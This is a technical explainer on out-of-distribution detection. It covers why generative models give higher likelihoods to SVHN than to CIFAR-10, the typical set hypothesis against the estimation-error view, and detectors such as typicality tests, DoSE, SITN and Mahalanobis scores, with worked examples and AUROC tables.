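# Overconfident predictions on out-of-distribution inputs that lie inside the support of the training distribution

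## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. A neural network returns an output for any input of the right shape, even one unrelated to its task, and the output is often confident. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving system, which should warn the driver and hand over control when the scene is unlike anything in its training data. This requires a signal that separates familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. The obvious signals sometimes indicate that an unfamiliar scene is familiar, and researchers disagree about why.

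Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles labels a picture of a house number "truck" with 98% confidence. One explanation is that the picture lies inside the "support" of the training distribution, meaning that the process behind the training photographs could, very rarely, have produced it, and that errors in what the classifier learned there happen to give it a high score. People usually credit this explanation to Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, but it differs from what they wrote. They attribute the idea that such inputs lie inside the support to the view they argue against. They think house numbers probably lie outside the support, and they blame the model's errors in that outside region. They also write about models that estimate how probable an image is. The version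 about classifier scores comes from a sentence in Adila and Kang (2021), in *Understanding Out-of-distribution*.

### Distribution, support, density and mass

A distribution assigns a probability to everything that a source can produce. A fair die's distribution gives each number from 1 to 6 a probability of one sixth. Let P be the distribution behind the training data and Q any other distribution. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from P and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from Q. Most of the field uses "OOD" more narrowly. Yang and colleagues explain that researchers usually target semantic shift, where the new inputs belong to classes absent from the training data, rather than covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes (cartoon cats in place of photographed ones).

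The support of a distribution is the region where its probability or density is above zero, meaning the inputs it can produce. For example, the support of a standard six-sided die is the set of numbers from 1 to 6. Suppose a second die, Q, has faces numbered 5 to 10, so the two supports overlap at 5 and 6. A roll of 9 must have come from Q, but a roll of 5 could have come from either die. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on which distribution it came from, and we can't always tell that from the input alone.

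When a quantity varies continuously, the probability of any exact value is zero, so statisticians work with density, which is probability per unit of volume at a point. Mass is the total probability of a region. A region can have high density but little mass. Suppose a distribution P on the number line spreads 99% of its probability evenly between 1 and 2, and the remaining 1% evenly between 0 and 0.001. The density is 0.99 on the longer interval and 10 on the shorter one, yet a draw from P has only a 1% chance of landing in the shorter one.

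Image distributions have thousands of dimensions, and in that many dimensions the region of highest density can hold almost none of the probability mass. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) illustrates this with the standard Gaussian, the bell curve extended to *d* dimensions. Its density peaks at the centre, but virtually all its mass lies in a thin shell at a distance of about √*d*. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, which would put the shell about 55 units from the centre.

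An OOD input can fall in three places relative to P, and much of the dispute is about which of them the troublesome inputs occupy. The number-line example has all three:

| Where the OOD input falls | Example point | Density of P at that point | Mass of P in that region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the support | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside the support, where P has little mass | 0.0005 | 10 | 1% |
| Inside the support, where P has much mass | 1.5 | 0.99 | 99% |

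An input outside the support has zero density, so anyone who knew P exactly could detect it. Where P has much mass, the input looks like ordinary training data, and a detector that rejected it would also have to reject a great deal of ordinary data. Where P has little mass but the input is still inside the support, detection depends on how that mass is spread. A density threshold would catch the OOD input if the mass lies at low density over a wide area, but would miss it if the mass lies at high density over a tiny area, as on the sliver.

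With real images, nobody can look up whether an input lies inside the support of P. The training set is a finite sample from P, so we can't tell from the absence of house numbers in 50,000 photographs whether their probability is zero or just very small.

### What a model outputs, and how it can be wrong

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of its inputs. Most of the kinds discussed here return a density or a probability for each image, and the literature calls either one the image's likelihood. Estimation error is the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the true one. A model fitted to draws from the number-line distribution would have estimation error outside the support if it returned a density of 0.2 at the point 5, where the true density is zero, and inside the support if it returned 15 on the sliver, where the true density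 is 10. Many generative models return a positive density for every possible image, so a positive density for a house number is not evidence that the true distribution could have produced that image.

A classifier does something else. It learns which label goes with an input, and for each label it computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

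probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ₖ is the logit for class *k*. Say that a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives a picture the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, with a sum of 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding. Confidence is the largest of them, here 0.94 for "cat". Logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 would give a confidence of only 0.40, not far above the minimum of one third for three classes.

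Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 6 to each score in the first example gives 10, 7 and 6, which raises the largest logit from 4 to 10 but leaves the confidence at 0.94. A claim about high logits therefore need not hold for high confidence, or vice versa. Classifiers are also subject to estimation error. If 70% of the training source's blurry pictures of a certain kind show cats and the classifier returns 0.95 for "cat", the extra 0.25 is error.

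Confidence-based detection flags an input as OOD when a score computed from the logits falls below a threshold. The score may be the softmax confidence, the maximum logit, or a combination of all the logits such as the energy score. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how, in image classifiers, ID inputs tend to get a larger maximum logit than OOD inputs, while OOD inputs typically get higher logits for the remaining classes. The method relies on this tendency. OOD inputs with a high maximum logit are exceptions to it, and how common they are depends on the model and the data.

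AUROC measures how well a detector separates in-distribution (ID) inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It is the chance that a random ID input scores as more in-distribution than a random OOD input. Suppose higher scores mean more in-distribution, three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to rank OOD inputs as more in-distribution than ID inputs.

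FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If the threshold accepts 95 of 100 ID images and 60 of 100 OOD images, FPR@95 is 0.60. Lower values are better. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) use nearly the same name for the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, so the two figures are not comparable. AUROC is the same under either convention.

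### The observation that started the dispute

Four image datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour images of the same size, cropped from Google Street View, that show digits on buildings. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing in the same format. Because the formats match within each pair, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can process SVHN images directly, and a model trained on Fashion-MNIST can do the same with MNIST images.

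A long-standing proposal was to use a generative model as a guard: estimate the density of each input and refuse to classify anything with a low one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put the proposal to the test with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a network *f* that maps each image *x* to a point *z* in a space of simple Gaussian noise, in such a way that the mapping can run backwards. That makes the density exactly computable:

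log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The first term is the density of the noise point, and the second corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues reported results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN. After training on Fashion-MNIST, it averaged 2.958 on Fashion-MNIST test images and 1.833 on MNIST. Fewer bits per dimension mean higher density, so in both cases the unfamiliar images got the higher density. Each CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between them adds up to some 3,300 bits per image. The typical SVHN image therefore got a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times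 that of the typical CIFAR-10 image.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for this result. Outliers were not responsible, since the whole histogram of SVHN densities lay to the right of the CIFAR-10 one. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, gave the same ordering. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the curves for the two datasets never crossed, and averaging five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. The stretching term in the formula at first seemed to be the cause, but the reversal persisted in a version of Glow where that term is the same for every image. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10.

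Hendrycks and colleagues found the same reversal in PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, its likelihoods separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.158, far worse than guessing. The same model separated CIFAR-10 from Gaussian noise perfectly, so the failure did not extend to all unfamiliar inputs.

These models are old, but a newer flow, ResFlow, gives the same central result. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, used its raw likelihood and got an AUROC of 0.026 with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, and 0.997 with the roles exchanged. The result for the other pair looks less solid, because their AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST was 0.88, which is not a reversal. They enlarged the images and copied the grey channel three times, so the model or the preprocessing could explain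 the difference from 2018.

The effect also appears within a single dataset. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density and found smooth, plain pictures at the top and busy ones at the bottom. The rankings from a pixel-predicting transformer, a diffusion model and PixelCNN++ correlated at 0.73, 0.76 and 0.90 with how well JPEG compresses each image. When they trained Glow on a single complex photograph, the ranking of the test images stayed much the same. SVHN images are mostly plain, so any explanation of the SVHN result should ideally cover this pattern too.

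### Three explanations

The true-density explanation holds that the models' density estimates are right. On this view, the house-number images in SVHN have high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10, but they never turn up among its samples because the region they occupy has very little mass. They would therefore lie inside the support, and those who hold this view want detectors to check whether an input is typical of the training distribution instead of whether its density is high. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, but they based this on pixel statistics, which showed that SVHN has roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. That doesn't establish that SVHN lies inside the support, because two datasets can have such statistics even if their distributions have no possible images in common.

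Zhang and colleagues defend the estimation-error explanation, in which house-number images probably have zero true density, and so lie outside the support, but the model estimates their density wrongly. The claim in circulation combines this cause, model error, with the true-density explanation's view that the images lie inside the support. The combination is consistent, because a model can also be wrong inside the support. However, an argument for error outside the support does not establish error inside it.

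The wrong-measure explanation holds that neither density nor confidence measures what a detector needs, however accurate the model is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the chance that an input came from another source depends on how probable the input is under that source as well as under P, and a model of P gives only the probability under P. Their example for classifiers is a network trained to tell cats from dogs that is then given an image of an airplane. If the airplane happens to share the features that distinguish cats from dogs, the network will confidently label it a cat or a dog.

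*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) analyzes a detector that uses softmax confidence, with its threshold set to accept 95% of the training data. The detector catches an OOD input only if the input falls closer to the boundary between classes than that 95% does. A density estimator needs only that the input fall outside the clusters of training data. If the classes are cats and dogs, an airplane that lands far from both clusters but well over on the cat side of the boundary passes the confidence test, even if the training and OOD distributions have disjoint supports and the network has never mistaken a cat for a dog.

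## The view that out-of-distribution inputs can lie inside the support

Under the true-density explanation, images of house numbers lie where the training distribution P has high density but very little mass. Zhang and colleagues call this the typical set hypothesis, after the set of inputs whose log-probability under P is close to the average. The hypothesis implies that the support of P overlaps with that of the house-number distribution, in which case no detector can separate the two distributions perfectly.

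### The densest point of a Gaussian

The intuition comes from high-dimensional Gaussians. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used one with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the matching example is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-density is

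log *p*(*x*) = −1536 log(2π) − ‖*x*‖²/2

where ‖*x*‖ is the distance from the centre. The last term is zero at the centre, which makes the centre the densest point. For a random draw, ‖*x*‖² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it comes to about 3,072, and the log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the centre. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so a gap of one nat is a factor of about 2.72.) The centre is therefore some 10⁶⁶⁷ times as dense as a typical draw.

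Draws almost never land near the centre, though. They lie about 55.4 units from it, and the chance that one lands within 50 units is below one in ten trillion. Their log-density has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, and the log-density at the centre is 39 standard deviations above their average. Draws lie far from the centre because volume grows very quickly with distance. A ball of radius 50 has 2³⁰⁷² times the volume of a ball of radius 25. This growth outweighs the fall in density up to a distance of about 55.4, beyond which the density falls faster than the volume grows.

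Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, took the definition of the typical set from information theory. For a single input it is

H(P) − ε ≤ −log *p*(*x*) ≤ H(P) + ε

where H(P) is the entropy, meaning the average of −log *p*(*x*) over draws from P, and ε is a chosen tolerance. For the standard Gaussian the condition simplifies to ½ |3072 − ‖*x*‖²| ≤ ε. With a tolerance of 100 nats, the typical set is a shell between 53.6 and 57.2 units from the centre, and about 99% of draws fall inside it. The centre misses it by 1,436 nats.

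### From the Gaussian to images

Deep generative models show something similar. In their typicality paper, Nalisnick and colleagues recall that an all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, yet nobody had seen the model generate one. Their CIFAR-10 model likewise never generated anything that looked like a house number. These observations are about the models, and Nalisnick and colleagues discuss the typical set of the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that later authors applied the idea to the data distribution itself, which is a further step because a model can have a dense region that the true distribution lacks.

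The 2018 remark that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 came with a separate argument. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated a model's log-density around the average image by a quadratic curve. If datasets P and Q share the same average image *x*₀, then

average log-density of Q − average log-density of P ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log *p*(*x*₀) (Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

Here ∇² log *p* is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, which describes its curvature, Σ is each dataset's covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the log-density curves downwards from *x*₀, as a Gaussian's does, the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher average density because its images lie closer to the peak.

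For the version of Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, the formula reduces to a sum over the three colour channels. Each channel contributes the amount by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's, multiplied by a non-negative number. The variances, summed over pixel positions, were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN's variance is lower in every channel, so the approximation predicts a higher density for SVHN whatever weights the model has learned. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of both datasets by pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, the density of both rose as predicted.

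This explains Glow's behavior well, but it is weak evidence about the true density of house numbers, because the prediction holds for any weights, including those of a badly fitted model.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, built a test case in which they knew the true distribution. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated its output distribution as the true one. The model generates each image from a short list of random numbers, the latent code, and they made outliers by setting half of the code to zero. That moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian, so the outliers tend to have a higher true density than ordinary samples, and an accurate model should also assign them a higher density. A PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 ordinary samples did so. The experiment shows that OOD images can have a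 high true density. However, this kind of autoencoder gives every image a positive density, which guarantees that the outliers lie inside the support, but there is no such guarantee for real photographs.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the Gaussian analogy. The log-density of Gaussian draws stays close to its average because the coordinates are independent, but the pixels of a photograph are not independent. Wang and colleagues knew of comparable results only for log-concave distributions, which cannot have several separate peaks, and for stationary ergodic processes, sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout, and neither describes photographs. The gap also appears in practice. When Bomatter and colleagues scored CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images with a flow trained on CIFAR-10, both the highest and the lowest likelihoods belonged to CIFAR-10 images, so some ordinary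 images of the kind the model was trained on are far from typical in the technical sense.

### The typicality test

A density threshold flags an input if its log-density is too low. The typicality test flags it if its log-density is too far from the average in either direction. Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test for batches of M images, where M can be 1:

1. Train a generative model and average −log *p*(*x*) over the training images. This estimates the entropy. (Averaging over images that the model generates is the more obvious choice, but it detected OOD inputs less well.)
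2. Draw many random batches of M images from a held-out part of the training data, and record how far each batch's average lies from the training average.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99% of those batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further away than that.

In the 2018 Glow results, the model averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its CIFAR-10 training images. The average for CIFAR-10 test images differed from that by only 0.078, while the average for SVHN differed by 0.997. The typicality test would therefore flag SVHN, but a density threshold would accept it more readily than either set of CIFAR-10 images.

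The likelihoods of single images vary much more than batch averages do, so the test is less reliable on small batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs in 100 classes, even with 150 images in each batch.

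A guard for a classifier has to judge images one at a time. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived a bound that shows why this is harder. If *q* is the model's density and *s* the batch size, then

chance that a batch from P falls outside the typical set ≤ (KL(P, *q*)² + Var[log *q*(*x*)] / *s*) / ε²

KL(P, *q*) measures how far the model *q* is from P, and training makes it small. The variance term shrinks only as the batch grows, so it is not reduced for a single image.

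Morningstar and colleagues also proposed a broader test, DoSE. It computes several statistics for each image, estimates how common each value is among the training images, and flags images whose values are rare. They describe this as using the "probability of the model probability". For Glow the statistics are the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the density of the noise point and the stretching term. Their AUROCs for single images, which include CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, were:

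| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 |

Typicality fixes the well-known failure of plain likelihood but does slightly worse where plain likelihood already worked. It does poorly with CelebA as the training set because faces and CIFAR-10 images get nearly the same log-likelihoods. Suppose the log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, and faces usually score −5 on the first and −3 on the second, while CIFAR-10 images score −3 and −5. Both total −8, so a test on the total cannot separate them. DoSE does better there because it tests each term separately.

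These results are consistent with the typical set hypothesis, but also with other explanations. Zhang and colleagues interpret such tests as correcting for a model that wrongly assigns high density to inputs outside the support.

### The coin-flip objection

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is flipped 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³. That is 3²⁵, or about 8.5 × 10¹¹, times the probability of any one sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails. Yet the typical set excludes the all-heads sequence and includes sequences with close to 75 heads, because there are so many of them. About 2.4 × 10²³ sequences have exactly 75 heads, and their combined probability is about 9%.

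Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual reasons for using the typical set, that it is small and holds nearly all the probability, don't justify choosing it over other sets. Suppose one sequence in the set, say 75 heads followed by 25 tails, is replaced with all heads. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable, but now all heads counts as in-distribution and the removed sequence as OOD. The typical set differs in that its members are almost equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why OOD detection should need that.

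Nalisnick and colleagues had conceded part of this in a footnote to the typicality paper, where they note that the typical set is not the smallest set with high probability, though its size is of the same order. This concession is larger than it looks, because the smallest set that holds, say, 95% of the probability consists of the most probable sequences, which are the ones a plain density threshold accepts.

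The best reply is to give up the claim about single points. Someone who sees 100 heads in a row has good reason to suspect a different coin, because a two-headed coin would produce that sequence with certainty, which makes it about 3 trillion times likelier than under the 75% coin. No coin of any bias makes a given sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails likelier than the 75% coin does. So if the plausible alternatives are coins with other biases, it makes sense to flag sequences with too many heads as well as those with too few. On this reading, typicality is a test for other sources that would leave a recognizable pattern. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) similarly treats typicality as a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data could plausibly have come from a given distribution, and proves bounds on the test's error rates. Zhang and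 colleagues themselves accept that typicality tests can detect OOD inputs concentrated in regions of high density and low mass.

The reply rescues the test, but the choice of alternatives now determines which inputs count as suspicious, which the typical set was supposed to do. For example, the sequence of 75 heads followed by 25 tails has exactly the expected number of heads, so the typicality test accepts it, but anyone who thought the coin might have been switched partway through would find it highly suspicious.

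A test for that kind of pattern already exists for images. Wang and colleagues predict each value in an image from the values before it and keep the prediction errors. For ID images the errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise. The test statistic is

Q = *d* Σₗ ρₗ²

where *d* is the number of values and ρₗ is the correlation between errors *l* positions apart. Chance alone contributes about 1 to Q for each distance *l*. In an image with 3,072 values, a correlation of 0.1 at a single distance contributes about 31. This catches patterns that the typicality test misses, such as a noise vector that lies exactly on the Gaussian shell but repeats itself every two positions.

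Even with a linear predictor, the white-noise test had an AUROC of 0.95 with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. The linear predictor corresponds to an ordinary Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The likelihood under that Gaussian had an AUROC of 0.02 with a one-sided threshold and 0.76 with a two-sided one, so the reversal does not require a deep network. But the linear white-noise test had an AUROC of only 0.60 against CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, which suggests that it detects differences in texture more than differences in subject.

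### Tests in noise space and feature space

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) notes that the typical set is hard to specify for an arbitrary distribution but easy for a Gaussian. A flow maps every image to a point in Gaussian noise, and Choi and colleagues had already tried measuring how far that point lies from the shell, which is 55.4 units from the origin. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.744 against SVHN and only 0.229 against CelebA. The problem was partly the model, since a perfect flow would map CIFAR-10 images onto the shell, but theirs mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to average distances between 42 and 54 from the origin. This is a problem for the hypothesis, which relies on the model's densities being right.

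Choi and colleagues called it premature to treat typicality as the sole explanation, because another score, WAIC, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly. WAIC averages the log-density over five separately trained models and subtracts the variance between them. It is highest at the centre of a Gaussian, so it should have missed inputs with high density and low mass. However, Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result, Morningstar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.143, and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332.

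The method that Bomatter and colleagues published in May 2026, Signal in the Noise (SITN), makes fuller use of the noise space. It uses a continuous normalizing flow, which moves points gradually along learned paths between noise and images. If an image came from P and the flow is accurate, the 3,072 entries of its noise vector should look like 3,072 independent draws from a bell curve. One image therefore supplies a whole sample to test. SITN computes two statistics:

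- The Anderson-Darling statistic sorts the entries and measures how far their distribution departs from the bell curve.
- The spectral statistic divides the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for pure noise and higher when the entries contain a repeating pattern.

SITN ranks each statistic against its values on held-out ID images and takes the higher rank as the OOD score. Users can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance without any OOD data. An inaccurate flow makes SITN miss more OOD inputs but does not cause more false alarms.

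With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, SITN had an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN, compared with 0.790 for typicality, 0.802 for DoSE and 0.105 for likelihood on the same flow. Against CelebA, SITN scored 0.671 and typicality scored 0.421, which is below chance. Across 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and snow, SITN averaged 0.85, DoSE 0.78 and typicality 0.69. SITN's main weakness is plain backgrounds, because the flow leaves large uniform patches visible in the noise. As a result, SITN also flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Bomatter and colleagues think the network's architecture is the likely cause, which would make this a model error on inputs that certainly lie inside the support.

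Other recent work applies typicality to learned features instead of pixels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, passed images through DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, without changing its weights. They then trained a small diffusion model on the resulting features and computed

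*T* = ‖*s*‖² / κ

where *s* is the gradient of the log-density and κ is minus the sum of its second derivatives. For the standard Gaussian, *T* equals ‖*x*‖²/*d*, so it is about 1 on the shell and 0 at the centre. Their detector, ReSCOPED, flags inputs whose *T* is unusual among ID inputs. With the largest DINOv3 model they tested and CIFAR-10 as ID, its AUROC was 0.969 against SVHN and also 0.969 against CIFAR-100, a pair on which earlier typicality tests had barely beaten chance.

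Barkley and colleagues compared ReSCOPED with a much simpler score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from their average, scaled by how much they normally vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance did as well, scoring 0.983 against SVHN and 0.970 against CIFAR-100. On a harder benchmark with ImageNet photographs, it averaged 0.887 and ReSCOPED averaged 0.882. A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to a low-density threshold under a fitted Gaussian, and it never flags an input for being too close to the centre. Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN when they used that kind of threshold on raw pixels. With good enough features, the one-sided threshold works about as well as typicality, which was meant to replace it.

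## Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's case for estimation error

A typicality test flags house numbers because their density under the model is unusually high. It would flag them even if that density were an estimation error, so its success doesn't show that their true density is high. Zhang and colleagues argue that the true density is probably zero. They first consider what any test can achieve given perfect knowledge of the training distribution P. They then assume that P overlaps with the house-number distribution, derive two consequences they find hard to believe, and conclude that the supports are probably disjoint and the models' density estimates wrong.

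### Every test has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues treat OOD detection as a hypothesis test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that the input came from P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution Q. The test reduces the input to one number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. They state in Proposition 1 that for every such score there is a Q on which the test does no better than guessing, even if the score uses the exact density of P.

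The proof builds this Q out of P. A score turns thousands of pixel values into one number, so many different inputs share the same score. Q gives each score the same probability as P does, but divides that probability differently among the inputs that share the score. The test therefore flags the same share of draws from both distributions at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5. For example, every face of a fair die has a probability of one sixth, so a test that scores a roll by that probability gives all six faces the same score and cannot distinguish the fair die from one that always lands on 6.

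Zhang and colleagues use a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, where the density depends only on the distance from the origin. They turn its draws (*x*₁, *x*₂) into two OOD distributions:

- Q flips the sign of *x*₂ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, so that all points end up in two of the four quadrants.
- R moves each point to (*z*, *z*), where *z*² = (*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2, so that all points end up on a diagonal line.

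Neither change affects a point's distance from the origin, so the log-density cannot detect Q or R, but other scores can. A test that flags points whose coordinates share a sign catches all of Q, though it also flags half of P, for an AUROC of 0.75. A test that flags points on the diagonal catches all of R and has a false-alarm rate of zero. Proposition 1 therefore means that every test misses some OOD distribution, but which one can differ from test to test. A comparison of tests is only useful once researchers have said which OOD distributions they care about.

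Zhang and colleagues add that the typicality test is no better than chance whenever a log-density test is no better than chance. This is true if the log-densities of ID and OOD inputs have identical distributions, as in the Gaussian example, but not in general, because the typicality test measures distance from the average log-density in both directions. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the typicality test did far better than chance, while the log-density test did far worse than chance.

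Proposition 1 makes the choice of OOD distributions central, but it does not favour either explanation of the house-number result. Its proof only uses OOD distributions Q with the same support as P. If the only OOD distributions that matter have supports disjoint from P's, the true density separates them from P perfectly.

### What overlap implies

According to Proposition 2, if Q has a positive probability of producing an input inside the support of P, every test has a non-zero probability of error. Some inputs could then have come from either distribution, so a test must either accept them and miss draws from Q or flag them and raise false alarms on draws from P. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped, no detector could separate them perfectly, which Zhang and colleagues consider a reason to doubt that the datasets overlap.

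As worded, the proposition fails for continuous distributions. If P is a standard Gaussian on the number line and Q always produces 0.5, which lies inside P's support, a test that flags only 0.5 catches every draw from Q. Its false-alarm rate is zero because a continuous distribution gives any single point zero probability. The distribution R in the paper's own example is another exception, since it lies entirely inside the support of the two-dimensional Gaussian and the diagonal test still separates them without error. The mistake in the proof is to assume that a test which accepts draws from P with probability 1 must accept every point in P's support, when it can reject a set of points that has zero probability.

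The proposition holds if overlap means shared mass, so that any region containing all of Q's probability also contains some of P's. Distributions over digital images share mass whenever their supports overlap. Each value in a CIFAR-10 image is one of 256 levels, so there are finitely many possible images, and any image in both supports has positive probability under both distributions.

Even then, a non-zero error can be negligible. Suppose that P puts a mass of 10⁻⁶ on the region where all of Q lies. A test that flags the whole region catches every draw from Q and raises, on average, one false alarm per million draws from P. No existing benchmark could distinguish that from perfect detection. A dataset of 60,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10, would contain 0.06 images from the region on average. The typical set hypothesis places house numbers in just this kind of region, with high density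 and very little mass. Proposition 2 is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

### A wrong model can beat the true one

The other consequence is that, under overlap, a wrong model of P can detect a given Q better than the true density of P does. The construction uses the likelihood ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* and *q* are the densities of P and Q. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, a test that thresholds this ratio catches at least as much of Q as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. It therefore has the highest possible AUROC. Now take a model with the density

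*m*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (*C* · *q*(*x*))

where the constant *C* makes the total probability 1. A threshold on *m* is equivalent to a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so this model is the best possible detector of Q, although it misrepresents P. A case with three possible inputs shows the effect:

| Input | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Ratio P/Q | Probability under the wrong model |
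|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.36 |

The true probabilities rank A highest, but Q usually produces A too, so their AUROC is only 0.355 (counting ties as half). The wrong model ranks A lowest and has an AUROC of 0.655.

Zhang and colleagues state that the constructed model is strictly better than P whenever it differs from P. They overlook that AUROC depends only on how a model ranks inputs. For example, let P and Q be Gaussians with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 4. The density of P and the ratio of P's density to Q's both fall steadily with distance from zero, so they rank all inputs in the same order. The constructed model is a Gaussian with variance 4/3, so it differs from P, but both have an AUROC of 0.705.

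In another Gaussian example, from Li and colleagues, a model can detect OOD inputs better by fitting P worse. ID inputs have mean 0, OOD inputs have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 has an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the mean at −1 has an AUROC of 0.919, because it gives lower densities to points on the right, where the OOD inputs are. As the model's mean moves further left, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921 and the model's distance from P grows without limit.

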